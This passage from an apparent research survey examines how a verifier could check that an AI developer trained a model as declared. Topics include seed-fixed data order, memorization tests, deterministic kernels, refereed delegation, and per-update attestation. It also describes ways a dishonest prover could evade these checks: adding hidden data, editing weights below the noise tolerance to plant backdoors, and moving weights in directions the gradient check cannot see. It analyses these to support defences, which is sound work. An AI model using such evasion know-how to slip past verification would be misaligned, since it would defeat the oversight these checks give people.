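The prover chooses the number s_rand, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. s_rand has 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion seeds. Trying them all would not help much, since even 100 examples can be split into two segments of 50 in about 10^29 ways. A prover could get more seeds by making small edits to the data, but it would still be guessing. This argument assumes that H is a perfectly random function. No real hash function is, and Choi and colleagues leave finding a suitable replacement to others.

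A forger might instead keep its false dataset, accept the order that comes with it, and search for a seed whose initial weights lead to the stolen or disguised model. The paper argues informally that this is infeasible for most deep networks. Reordering the units in a hidden layer and their connections leaves the network's behaviour unchanged but gives a different list of weights. Ten units have 3.6 million orderings, and a hundred have about 10^158. All orderings of the same initial weights are equally likely, and training from each one gives final weights reordered in the same way. If these final weights are far apart, a random seed has almost no chance of leading close to the forger's target. They are not far apart for simple linear models, which always converge to the same solution, and the paper doesn't establish exactly when the condition holds.

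The scheme also works when data arrives in instalments, each with its own seed, provided each instalment is large enough to rule out guessing. Like Shavit's precommitment, it does not cover data that the model generates during training.

A prover can still prepare a deception before the run by computing the seed from a clean dataset, following the prescribed order, and secretly adding examples to some of the batches. This forgery is a case of data addition, and the seed still matches the report.

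### What a model remembers of its latest data

A seed fixes the order in which the prover should have used the data, but the verifier still has to confirm that the checkpoints came from training in that order. Repeating every segment would settle this but would take as much compute as the original run. Choi and colleagues found that a model fits recently seen examples unusually well and that this effect fades as training continues. The verifier can look for this effect as a sign of the training order, which takes less compute.

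They measure it by comparing the loss on an example d with the average loss on the validation set:

M(d, W) = (average validation loss at W) − (loss on d at W)

A positive value means that the model does better on d than on comparable text it has never seen. Some text is easier to predict than other text, so the more telling quantity is the change over one segment, which the paper calls the memorization delta:

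Δ(d, i) = M(d, W_i) − M(d, W_(i−1))

Suppose the average validation loss falls from 3.22 to 3.20 over a segment, while the loss on one document falls from 3.21 to 3.05. M rises from 0.01 to 0.15, so Δ is 0.14. A document the model did not see in that segment would typically have a Δ near zero.

To test the order, the verifier finds the median Δ over examples from the whole run and counts how many examples from the reported segment exceed it. If the prover used a different random order, each example has an even chance of exceeding the median, and the chance that at least 70 out of 100 do is about 1 in 25,000. A count that high is strong evidence that the model learned from many of those examples in that segment. The verifier can pool the counts from all segments, so it needs only a few examples from each.

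The test can identify which segment an example belongs to, but not its position within the segment. The protocol therefore requires at least two checkpoints per epoch, because with only one, the test could not distinguish one data order from another.

### How much data did the prover skip?

A segment can pass the order test even if the prover skipped part of its data. To estimate how much, the verifier looks at the examples the model seems to have learned least from. It computes Δ for the validation examples and finds the value that a share p of them, such as a tenth, fall below. It then measures what share of the reported training examples fall below the same value. The printed formula reverses the comparison and would count the highest tenth, but the paper's text and results make clear that the lowest tenth is intended.

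Let F be that share in honest training, F′ the share the verifier observes, and κ the fraction of the data that the prover skipped. The model never saw the skipped examples, so they should behave like validation examples, and a share p of them falls below the line. The rest behave as in honest training. Hence

F′ = (1 − κ) · F + κ · p

The first term can't be negative, so F′ is at least κ · p, and the verifier obtains an upper bound on the skipped fraction:

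λ = F′ / p ≥ κ

The verifier does not need to know F. Suppose p is 10 percent, and in honest training only 1 percent of the examples fall below the line. The formula then gives these values:

| Skipped fraction κ | Share below the line, F′ | Upper bound λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 percent | 0.10 |
| 5 percent | 1.45 percent | 0.145 |
| 50 percent | 5.5 percent | 0.55 |
| 95 percent | 9.55 percent | 0.955 |

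A verifier who samples 5,000 examples would find about 50 below the line in an honest segment and about 73 if the prover skipped 5 percent. The number varies by about 7 from sample to sample, so a verifier with honest segments for comparison would usually notice the difference. The test is less sensitive when the memorization effect is weaker. If F were 5 percent instead of 1, λ would be 0.5 even for an honest prover, and the bound would be of little use.

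λ is only an upper limit, so a high value does not prove that the prover skipped anything. Under the protocol, a high value is a reason to repeat that segment.

The derivation assumes that the prover skips examples at random, but a dishonest prover could choose to skip documents that closely resemble others in the same segment. The model would improve on the skipped documents anyway, so fewer of them would fall below the line, and λ could come out below the true fraction. The paper does not test this, but it reports that λ sometimes came out slightly below κ even with random skipping, because the share of skipped examples below the line is not always exactly p.

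### The experiments

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The run took 18,000 steps and used about 8.8 billion tokens (word fragments), just under one full pass through the dataset. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments of about 490 million tokens each. They also examined published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. Pythia's developers released the exact order of the training data.

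In the honest GPT-2 run, average memorization of each segment's data peaked at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. The pattern vanished when the researchers compared the checkpoints with a random data order. It persisted through a second epoch over the same data in a new order. In Pythia, the pattern was clearer in larger models. Near the end of training, when the learning rate is low, it was barely visible in the 70-million-parameter model but remained visible in the 1-billion-parameter model. A sample of 1 percent of the data was usually enough to detect the pattern, and sometimes 0.1 percent was enough.

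To test **gluing**, the researchers switched from one GPT-2 run to another after the ninth checkpoint. The distance between successive checkpoints jumped at the join, as Jia and colleagues had predicted. The later checkpoints also showed no memorization of the data from before the join, whereas an honestly trained model still shows some memorization of older segments. A forger can avoid the jump by inserting checkpoints on the straight line between the two runs. The researchers spaced these so that the validation loss matched the honest curve exactly. The inserted checkpoints still failed a memorization test that used 1 percent of the data, because mixing two sets of weights doesn't make a model memorize the data it was supposedly just trained on.

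**Subtraction.** GPT-2 skipped 0, 5, 50 or 95 percent of a segment's data, and the researchers computed λ on 20 random samples, each containing 1 percent of the examples. The λ values consistently separated the honest segments from the others, even when GPT-2 had skipped only 5 percent of the data. When it had skipped 50 percent, the Δ values formed two separate humps, one for the examples the model had seen and one for those it had not.

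**Addition.** The memorization test completely failed to detect added data, even when the researchers added 50 percent more to a segment. The size of the weight change did reveal it. The researchers added either 50 percent more web pages or 5 percent more data as GitHub code, in the first, tenth or last segment. Each time, the weights moved noticeably further than in neighbouring segments, and repeating the segment with the declared data produced weights too far from the reported checkpoint. A prover could keep the weight change normal by deleting as much data as it adds, but the subtraction test should catch that. A prover could also spread the additions over the whole run, which would raise all the weight changes together so that none stands out. The protocol therefore also repeats a few randomly chosen segments.

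The researchers didn't test non-uniqueness attacks, which include the altered images and tiny learning rates that defeated proof-of-learning. Their claim that the protocol stops these attacks depends on the argument about seeds.

### What an audit would cost

For each segment, the verifier computes losses for a sampled share α of the data four times. It needs losses on the segment's own examples at the checkpoints before and after, on the validation examples, and on examples from the rest of the run. Computing a loss takes about a third as much computation as a training step on the same example. With α at 1 percent, the total is 4 × 0.01 / 3, or 1.3 percent of the computation used for training. The paper's introduction gives this figure as the minimum computation needed.

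It does not include repeating any segments. The GPT-2 run has only 18 segments, so each repeat adds 5.6 percent of the training compute, and repeating three brings the total to about 18 percent. Closer checkpoints would reduce the compute for each repeat but take more storage. The verifier needs the repeats because they are the only way to confirm a suspected addition or subtraction, and the random ones are needed to estimate how far the weights should normally move.

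### What would go unnoticed

The authors say that their method misses small additions and so cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The smallest addition in their experiments was 5 percent of a segment, or about 25 million tokens, enough for some 250 books of 100,000 tokens each. A single book would be 0.02 percent of the segment. Repeating the segment helps detect an addition only if the added data moved the weights by more than the tolerance, so this check faces the problem that Suliman and colleagues studied.

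A prover could also edit the weights directly. A change smaller than the reproduction error looks like hardware noise, and Choi and colleagues warn that such a change could be enough to install a backdoor.

A prover could also hide extra data by training with a lower learning rate than it reports, so that the weights move no further than usual. Repeating the segment at the reported rate should expose this, but the tests that need little compute would not flag the segment, so the verifier would have to pick it by chance. Attackers could also combine these methods in ways not tested in the paper, and it is uncertain how far a prover can manipulate its settings without harming the model.

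### Testing the training order on a finished model

All of these tests need the intermediate checkpoints. But in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a finished model still retains a trace of the order of its training data. A palimpsest is a parchment that was scraped and reused, with the older text still faintly legible. Similarly, later training examples only partly overwrite what a language model learned from earlier ones.

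The paper describes a developer who suspects that another company's product is built on her model. She measures the probability that the other model assigns to each of her training examples, then computes the rank correlation ρ between these probabilities and the examples' positions in her training run. If she shuffled her data at random, any correlation with an unrelated model would be due to chance, so she can calculate an exact p-value. She must already know the order of her training data, because the method does not reconstruct it from the model.

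The correlations are small, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. For n examples and a correlation of ρ, the test statistic is roughly ρ · √n. A correlation of 0.01 over 10,000 examples gives a statistic of 1, which would be exceeded by chance about one time in six. Over a million examples, the same correlation gives 10, and the p-value is below 10^−22. Comparing each probability with that from an unrelated model accounts for text that is easy to predict anyway, and reduces the number of queries needed about tenfold.

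Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that other developers had made by fine-tuning Pythia and OLMo, another family with published training data. In all but six cases, the p-value was about 10^−8 or lower. The three clearest failures among the Pythia derivatives were small models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text. In one OLMo model with 7 billion weights, they could still detect the order of the first epoch after training on another 544 billion tokens.

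The test also revealed an apparent error in published documentation. Researchers often use the model pythia-2.8b-deduped to study how training works. According to its documentation, it was trained on a version of its dataset without duplicates, but its correlation with the order of the version with duplicates had a p-value of 10^−60. The paper concludes that the developers trained it on the version with duplicates.

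A treaty verifier could not use the test in the same way, because it can't assume that the reported order is genuine. A prover could take any dataset, sort it by how probable the finished model finds each example, and report the result as the training order, which would give an almost perfect correlation. A seed computed from the data would prevent this, since it would dictate the order. The two methods could then complement each other, although neither paper proposes combining them. The verifier would have to demand a very low p-value, because a prover who tries all 4.3 billion values of s_rand can expect to get a p-value near 2 × 10^−10 by luck.

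Even then, a significant correlation would only show that the declared run contributed to the model, so a prover who followed the declared order and added secret data would still pass. But the test needs no checkpoints, and it works even when the model's owner allows only ordinary text queries. A developer who wants to keep most of its data secret could disclose the order of one part, such as the Wikipedia articles.

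*Fresh in memory* (2025) comes closer to recovering an order that the tester does not already know, though only for whole stages of training. The researchers fine-tuned a model on six datasets in sequence, then examined its activations, the values its units take while it processes text. The average activations for the six datasets lay along a line in the order of training, with the most recent dataset at one end and data the model had never seen at the other. Another 30 epochs on a mixture of the data did not remove the pattern. When the researchers showed the model one of the datasets again, the results suggested that a dataset's position depends on how recently the model saw it rather than on when the model first saw it. A verifier might use this to check, for example, whether safety training came last, but no one in the experiment tried to hide the order.

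The evidence on scale is uneven. The memorization tests have results for models of up to 1 billion weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues studied models of up to 12 billion weights and datasets of up to 4 trillion tokens, but they measured what remains in a finished model, while Choi and colleagues' tests depend on the sharp rise in memorization after each segment. By the usual rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight and token, the GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. The largest OLMo run, with 7 billion weights, took about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, or one three-thousandth of that estimate. Choi and colleagues found that the memorization effect grows stronger with model size, which is encouraging for larger models, but their evidence for this comes from three sizes of a single model family.

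## How can training be repeated when hardware gives slightly different results?

Two honest repetitions of a training segment rarely end at exactly the same weights, so most verifiers accept a small difference, and most known forgeries stay within that difference. If honest parties could reproduce each other's weights bit for bit, the verifier could reject any difference. Some researchers have worked towards exact reproduction, while others have looked for better ways to tell the variation between honest runs from cheating.

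### Why the order of addition matters

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the result of a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

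Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, give the example of adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in 32-bit arithmetic. From left to right, the sum is 23.3828144. Adding 0.2 before the long number gives 23.3828125, about two millionths less. Rounding both sums to a 16-bit format gives 23.390625 and 23.375, a difference about 8,000 times larger, because only the first sum lies above the halfway point between these two neighbouring 16-bit numbers.

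Each value in a matrix multiplication is a sum of many products. A GPU, the type of chip that trains most large models, splits this work among thousands of parallel threads and then combines their partial sums. Several things can change the order:

- **The chip.** GPU models differ in their number of compute units and the size of their memory caches, so software divides the work differently on each.
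- **Timing.** Some kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU, let threads add to a shared total whenever they finish. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large language model, names this as a common cause of differences between training runs.
- **The batch.** *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) explains that a kernel may switch to a different method of summing when the batch size changes.
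- **The layout.** Dividing a model among eight chips instead of four changes which partial sums the chips combine, and when.

Random numbers can also differ between GPUs, even with the same seed. Srivastava and her co-authors found that one PyTorch function gave the same numbers on every GPU they tried only for lists of up to 40,960 values, so they built longer lists out of shorter ones.

### How much room does a tolerance leave?

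An experiment in *OVIG*, the commercial protocol with committee checks, measures how much a cheat can do below a threshold like the one in proof-of-learning. The attacker adds a second gradient to each update, which pushes the model towards a wrong answer on a chosen example, and makes it as large as the verifier's check allows. The targets were 100 examples for which the model only narrowly preferred the right answer. Against a limit on the Euclidean distance between weights, the attack changed this share of the answers:

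| Steps per segment | BERT-large | Qwen3-4B | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 400 | 11% | 31% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

Longer segments help the attacker because the verifier has to tolerate more noise from honest training. Testing the finished model is unlikely to reveal the change. In a related experiment, the attacker changed all ten of its chosen answers from ResNet-152, while the model's overall accuracy fell only from 93.14 to 93.06 percent. The table shows that a small weight difference can be deliberate and have an effect, but not that an attacker could install any behaviour, because these were the easiest answers to change.

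### Logging the rounding decisions

Srivastava and her co-authors have the prover train in 64-bit arithmetic, which is more precise than the finished model needs, and round the output of every layer to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs first appear in the last digits, so rounding usually erases them.

Rounding fails when a value falls near a rounding boundary. Suppose both parties round to whole numbers. If the prover gets 6.501 and the verifier gets 6.499, they round to 7 and 6, and their runs then diverge. The prover therefore records that it rounded up, and the verifier rounds up too. But copying the direction would cause an error when a value is already close to a whole number. If the prover gets 6.999 and the verifier gets 7.001, both should round to 7, but a verifier told to round up would get 8. The prover logs "ignore" for such values.

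With this log, the verifier can repeat the whole run and expect identical weights. Each side hashes its checkpoints into a Merkle tree. If the roots match, the audit is over. If they don't, the two sides compare hashes down the tree until they find the last checkpoint they agree on and the first one they dispute. A judge then only needs to repeat the training between those two checkpoints.

The researchers tested every pairing of three Nvidia GPUs, the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti. They trained ResNet-50 (23 million weights) from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2 (117 million weights). The weights matched exactly in every case. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as the baseline for the prover and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the verifier. The baseline seems to leave out only the rounding and the disk writes, so these figures may not include the extra time from switching to 64-bit arithmetic.

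The logs are large even after compression, at 91 to 96 megabytes per step for ResNet-50 and 18 to 20 for GPT-2. The paper compares the GPT-2 figure with the 2.78 gigabytes needed to save the model's weights at each step, which is over 140 times as much. But a prover who saves weights only every 100 steps needs about 28 megabytes per step on average, so the advantage mostly disappears. The logs for the full ResNet-50 run of about 78,000 steps would total about 7 terabytes, while the model itself fits in 100 megabytes.

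The verifier needs almost none of the logged rounding decisions. In each ResNet-50 step, the prover logged about 456 million decisions and the verifier needed about 25 of them. With coarser rounding, to 27 bits or fewer, it needed none. The logs could be tiny if the prover could predict which decisions the verifier would need, but nobody has shown how to do this reliably.

The method also gives a dishonest prover a little freedom. If the prover knows which GPU the verifier uses, it can work out which values the verifier will compute near a rounding boundary, and round each one in whichever direction suits it. With n such values, it can choose among up to 2^n models. All of them come from the declared data and settings, and Srivastava and colleagues argue that this rules out planting an arbitrary backdoor. They leave open what a prover could achieve by choosing carefully, and leave training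 spread over several chips to future work.

### Finding the first operation in dispute

A rounding log lets two parties get matching results, but someone still has to repeat the run. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) consider a client who can't do this themselves. They use refereed delegation, an idea from earlier work on ordinary computer programs. The client gives the same job to two or more provers and acts as referee if their results differ. If two provers start from the same state and finish in different ones, there must be a first operation where their results differ, and the client only has to check that one. As long as one prover is honest, the client gets the correct result.

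Take the 1,000-step run again, and suppose that one prover saves effort by doing one matrix multiplication in step 437 at lower precision. The search first finds the step:

1. Both provers send hashes of their checkpoints at steps 100, 200 and so on. The hashes agree up to step 400 and differ at step 500.
2. Both repeat steps 401 to 500 and send a hash every ten steps. These agree at step 430 and differ at step 440.
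3. Both repeat steps 431 to 440 and send a hash after each. These agree at step 436 and differ at step 437.

So far the referee has only compared short strings, and each prover has repeated 110 steps, or 11 percent of the run. With 100 checkpoints at each level instead of ten, each prover would repeat only about 1 percent of the run, but storing 100 checkpoints of a model with 8 billion weights takes a few terabytes, even without the optimizer state. The provers could avoid this search by hashing the model after every step, but one hash of a model that size took about 15 seconds on an ordinary processor.

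The referee next looks inside step 437. Any training step consists of a fixed sequence of operations, such as matrix multiplications and additions, for the forward pass, the gradients and the update. For each operation, the provers record what it was, where its inputs came from, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first record that differs and decides as follows:

- If the provers claim different operations or connections, the referee checks them against the model that the client specified.
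- If they claim different inputs, the referee traces the input to its source. Either it came from the agreed checkpoint, in which case only the honest prover can supply a valid Merkle path, or it came from an earlier operation whose output both sides have already accepted.
- If they claim different outputs from the same inputs, the referee repeats that operation.

In the low-precision multiplication, the provers' outputs differ, so the referee receives the inputs, multiplies the matrices and rejects the prover whose output doesn't match. The researchers estimate that a single operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The prover's commitment to step 437 covers all of these records, so the prover can't change them once the search has reached that step.

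All of this depends on honest provers getting identical results. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library that fixes the order of additions. In a matrix multiplication, the GPU can still compute different entries of the result in parallel, but it adds up the products for each entry in a set order. The extra time varies widely with the model and the GPU:

| Task | GPU | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
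| Training DistilBERT (66 million weights) | T4 | 258% |
| Training DistilBERT (66 million weights) | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Training Llama (1 billion weights) | T4 | 374% |
| Training Llama (1 billion weights) | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Fine-tuning Llama (8 billion weights) | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

Two provers training the 1-billion-weight model on the faster GPU would together use about 3.3 times the usual computing time. RepOps doesn't need a rounding log, and it doesn't rely on Srivastava and colleagues' assumption that hardware noise never changes the digits that remain after rounding. But it supports only 32-bit arithmetic, and it guarantees identical results only if each prover uses a single GPU. If all the provers are dishonest, the referee will reject all but one and accept that one's false result. For a treaty, the larger obstacle is that a second party would have to receive the data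 and do the entire training run.

### Comparing several cloud providers

In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) also use several providers, but accept that their results will differ. The client has one cloud provider do the whole training run and asks others to repeat randomly chosen segments. Honest providers should return similar models, while a provider that is also training the model to respond to a hidden trigger should return one that differs more.

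The client measures the distance between every pair of returned models and looks for the tightest cluster of distances, which should be those between honest providers' models. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then shows whether enough of the main provider's distances fit that cluster. The client measures distance with Zest, which compares how two models respond as parts of the same reference inputs are masked. It doesn't use the distance between weights, because an attacker can train a backdoored model whose weights stay close to those of an honest one.

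In the main test, 16 simulated providers trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and eight of them each inserted a different backdoor. The method correctly identified 99.6 percent of the malicious providers. It also worked with only three providers in total, and on larger image classifiers and some language tasks. It requires that malicious providers don't cooperate or use the same backdoor, because otherwise they could form their own tight cluster.

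Let T be the number of steps in the run, m the number of repeated segments, k the number of steps in each segment and n the number of providers. If a backdoor takes only one step to insert, the chance that the client repeats that step is m · k / T. Repeating the segments adds m · k · (n − 1) steps of training. In a run of 45 segments, repeating nine of them with three providers gives a 20 percent chance and adds 40 percent more training. An attacker may need more than one step, because a backdoor tends to fade if later training doesn't reinforce it.

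The test is less effective against smaller changes. *OVIG* reports a trial on Qwen3-4B, with one attacker and six honest providers, in which the attack on narrowly preferred answers still succeeded 64 percent of the time. The attack succeeded 86 percent of the time against the memorization test from Choi and colleagues, the same rate as with no check. Both results come from a competitor's simplified versions of the methods, and neither method was designed to stop this attack. Still, they suggest that checking a model's general behaviour can miss a few altered answers.

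### Checking gradients instead of weights

The *OVIG* protocol also allows for honest variation, but checks it weight by weight. A committee member repeats a segment from its first checkpoint and reaches weights close to the prover's next checkpoint. The member then computes the gradient at both sets of weights on the same batch, and takes the difference between the two gradients for each weight. An honest repetition should produce only small differences.

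To set limits on these differences, the model's owner first has several types of GPU repeat a short honest run. The owner records the differences as a profile of percentiles, such as the value that half of the differences stay below and the value that 95 percent stay below. Each limit is three times the corresponding percentile, and a segment fails if it exceeds any limit. The highest percentiles should reveal a large change to a few weights, which a single overall distance could hide.

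The researchers tested a language model, a text classifier, an image classifier and an image generator on nine Nvidia GPUs and one from AMD. Even with the original, lower limits, the check rejected at most 0.43 percent of honest segments. When the higher limits came from a different dataset, it rejected up to 1.1 percent. It caught every instance of four kinds of cheating: skipping a tenth of a batch, reusing old gradients, secretly using 16-bit arithmetic and altering the input data. It also cut the success rate of the attack on narrowly preferred answers to zero at every segment length in the table above.

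Long segments keep storage small. For a run of a million steps, the prover stores 46 gibibytes with a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, compared with 91 tebibytes with a checkpoint at every step. The run trained only 25 million of the model's 4 billion weights, and storing all 4 billion at the same 2,000-step intervals would take roughly 8 terabytes. If a committee of five repeats 5 percent of the segments, the reported overhead is 14.3 percent of the training computation, not counting the calibration. Five members each repeating 5 percent of the run would add 25 percent, so the lower figure probably depends on details of the set-up.

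The gradient check can also miss changes to the weights. The paper proves that the difference between the two gradients equals the difference in weights multiplied by the average curvature of the loss between them. If the prover moves the weights in a direction in which the loss on the test batch is flat, the gradient doesn't change and the check doesn't detect the move. A model with millions of trainable weights probably has many such directions, and the prover knows the test batch in advance. The protocol's guarantee covers only "gradient-visible" deviations. The strongest attack in the paper's tests pushed the weights as hard as possible in a fixed direction, and did not search for directions in which the check would miss the change.

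A prover who cheats in only one segment also has a 95 percent chance of escaping detection when the committee checks only 5 percent of the segments. To compensate, the protocol requires a deposit that the prover loses if caught. In the researchers' example the deposit is about $490, which would hardly deter a government.

### Deterministic kernels for large models

Exact repeatability helps developers find bugs. It also helps in reinforcement learning, where they often generate the model's answers with one program and train on them with another. If the two programs calculate slightly different probabilities, training works less well. Much of the recent progress has come from work on these problems rather than from research on verification.

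The slowdown from making results repeatable has been shrinking. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a set of kernels whose results don't depend on the batch size. They gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-weight model, but reduced the number of words generated per second by about 61.5 percent. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced the slowdown to about 34 percent and extended the approach to reinforcement learning. For training, *DASH* (2026) reports that the deterministic setting can reduce throughput by up to 37.9 percent. Its scheduling method speeds up one of the slowest parts, the gradient computation for attention, by up to 1.28 times on Nvidia's H800.

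Other work addresses differences caused by the number and type of chips. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) arranges additions in a fixed tree, so the result is the same however many chips share a matrix multiplication. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical outputs on three generations of Nvidia GPUs, though only for one type of layer and not for training.

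DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, makes the most ambitious claim about repeatable training in actual use. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company uses deterministic kernels from the first stage of training through to the finished product, with "minimal performance overhead". If so, exact repeatability is already practical for a leading model on its developer's own machines. A verifier would also need to get the same bits on chips that the developer doesn't control. *CertiSum* (2026) claims this property, with bitwise-identical training across hardware platforms and layouts in MXFP4, a 4-bit number format. But no outside party seems to have repeated part of a large multi-chip run and published a match yet.

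The exact matches that Srivastava and colleagues obtained in 2024 conflict with the claim in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) that trained models can't be reproduced bit for bit. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude from this claim that a matching hash can't show how a model was made. Their claim does fairly describe most models released so far, whose developers did not train them in a reproducible way.

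### What would exact matching change?

With exact matching, forgeries that rely on tolerance, such as those that use tiny learning rates, would fail. Data forging would become much harder, because even Suliman and colleagues' specially constructed batches left a small error. A small edit to the weights could no longer pass as hardware noise. Zhao and colleagues' payment scheme, which requires exact matches, would become usable.

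The verifier could also compare hashes instead of weights, and segments could be longer because errors would no longer build up. The prover would still need to keep some checkpoints as starting points for repeating the training.

With exact matching, however, a memory fault that flips one bit would make an honest prover fail, so the rules would need to allow for accidents without letting cheats pass off their changes as accidents. Exact matching also requires the prover to use deterministic kernels from the start, so models that already exist can only be checked with tolerance-based methods.

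For a treaty, how the work is divided among chips may matter more than the type of chip. Shavit's plan already allows for a separate trusted cluster for each chip type, but such a cluster would be much smaller than the data center that trained the model, so it would have to divide the work differently. It could reproduce the original results bit for bit only if the order of additions did not depend on the number of chips.

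## Can every update be recorded instead of a few checkpoints?

Two checkpoints record the weights at two moments, but the prover may have run undeclared updates between them. The verifier can detect these only by repeating that segment. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) described this gap a year before proof-of-learning, in a scheme that already combined hashed checkpoints with random checks. An attacker can declare an ordinary number of steps for one segment but run many more on harmful data, and random checks will usually miss that segment.

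A verifier could look for segments where the weights moved unusually far, but Berghoff points out that an attacker can alter neighbouring checkpoints to even out the jump. Distance is also unreliable when checkpoints are sparse. With five epochs between checkpoints, Chang and colleagues measured a largest distance of 0.021 in an honest log and 0.019 in a forged one, although the scheme they were testing relies on the honest log having the smaller value.

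Saving the full state after every update would take too much storage. A model with 2 billion weights and Adam's two running averages takes up about 24 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, so 100,000 updates would fill 2.4 petabytes. Most schemes therefore leave the updates between checkpoints unrecorded. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), for example, saves checkpoints at a chosen interval and recomputes the steps in between during verification, which requires deterministic arithmetic. *OVIG* repeats whole segments and tolerates small differences.

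### A record of each update

*Training Witnesses*, by Liu and Sharma, keeps a record of every update but stores short hashes instead of weights. A program called the attestor runs beside the training code on the prover's own machine and does the following for each update:

1. It computes a fingerprint of the current weights, a hash of the optimizer state and hashes of the batch, and writes them to the record.
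2. After the update, it adds the fingerprint of the new weights and a hash of the new optimizer state.
3. It hashes these entries together with the previous record and a secret, and turns the result into a random number. That number decides whether to check the update. In the experiments, this happened for 1 percent of updates.
4. To check an update, it goes back to the old weights and runs the declared training step again. It compares the resulting fingerprint, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight with what the prover's run produced.
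5. It adds a hash of the previous record and signs the new one. Each signing key serves for one record, and the attestor derives the next key from it.

The hashes link the records into a chain, so nobody can change an old record without breaking every later link. The random number depends on the fingerprint of the new weights, so the prover must finish the update before the number can be drawn. If the prover knew the secret, it could compute the number and keep adjusting a false update until that update was not selected for checking.

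Suppose a company trains on a secret batch between two recorded updates, steps 437 and 438 of the 1,000-step run. The fingerprint at the start of step 438 will differ from the one at the end of step 437, and the verifier will see this without repeating any training. If the company instead uses the secret batch during step 438 and declares only the permitted one, those fingerprints will match, and the attestor has a 1 percent chance of checking that step. The company is likely to get caught only if it does this in hundreds of updates.

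Berghoff's attack therefore still works on a smaller scale. The company could carry out thousands of hidden steps within one recorded update and avoid detection 99 percent of the time. The record contains only hashes of the fingerprints, so it doesn't show how far the weights moved. It can also include the model's highest output scores on each batch, which might reveal a large jump.

The attestor computes a secure hash of the whole batch and a faster hash of every sequence of a set number of consecutive tokens. To check whether a test question was in the declared data, a verifier hashes the question in the same way and searches the record. The search finds only exact matches, so it would miss a paraphrase or translation of the question.

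Data could also enter through the training code, for example as a large table of constants. The attestor therefore compiles the declared training step into a self-contained program, measures its size and signs it. The starting weights could carry data too. The verifier receives them, but if they come from an existing model, the record doesn't show what that model had already learned.

### How the fingerprint works

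Storing the whole model takes a lot of space because it has so many weights. The fingerprint replaces each row of a weight matrix with a smaller set of weighted sums of its entries, which the attestor then hashes. It computes these sums by multiplying the weight matrix by a fixed random matrix Q, whose columns have length one and are perpendicular to each other.

Two sums can reveal some changes to a row of four weights. The first sum adds up the weights, and the second multiplies them by 1, 2, 3 and 4 before adding. Changing one weight changes the first sum. Changing two weights keeps the first sum the same only if one weight rises by as much as the other falls, but then the second sum changes because the two weights have different multipliers. Changing three weights can keep both sums the same. For example, adding 1 to the first weight, subtracting 2 from the second and adding 1 to the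 third changes the first sum by 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 and the second by 1 − 4 + 3 = 0.

In general, a change δ to a row leaves the fingerprint intact only if

δQ = 0

With l sums, this gives l equations. Liu and Sharma show that when Q is generated from random numbers, then with probability 1, no change to l or fewer weights in a row can satisfy them all. An undetected change must therefore affect at least l + 1 weights in every row it alters.

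The single weight that the attestor compares during a check is meant to catch such changes, because a change that touches more weights is more likely to include that one. If p is the share of updates that the attestor checks, and an invisible change must touch at least G of the model's N weights, the chance that it escapes is at most

1 − p · G / N

plus a negligible allowance for someone breaking the hash function.

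This bound is weak for large models. Suppose a model has 2 billion weights in rows of 2,000, and the fingerprint keeps 100 sums per row. A change to one row that the fingerprint misses must alter 101 weights. The random weight has about a 5 in 100 million chance of being one of them, and the attestor compares it in only 1 percent of updates. Even if the prover altered a row this way in a million updates, the bound would guarantee only a 0.05 percent chance of detection.

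Ordinary cheating, such as training on undeclared data, is much easier to detect because it usually changes the fingerprint. With Adam, it also changes the running averages, which the attestor compares in full. The check is weakest against a prover who edits a few weights directly and chooses the edits so that the fingerprint still matches.

### What the proof assumes

If a record contains k invalid updates, the verifier accepts it with probability at most ε^k, where ε is the highest chance that any one invalid update escapes detection. This soundness theorem holds only if nobody can break the hashes and signatures, and if the draws are uniform and independent. The verifier must also give each run a single-use number and count an abandoned run as a failure. Otherwise, a prover could restart until the draws missed its invalid updates.

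The proof also assumes that the attestor runs as intended and ensures that each update starts from exactly the weights the last one produced. The fingerprint alone can't ensure this, because it misses some changes. Finally, the proof assumes exact arithmetic, and the paper relies on experiments to show that the fingerprint works despite rounding.

### Tests and overheads

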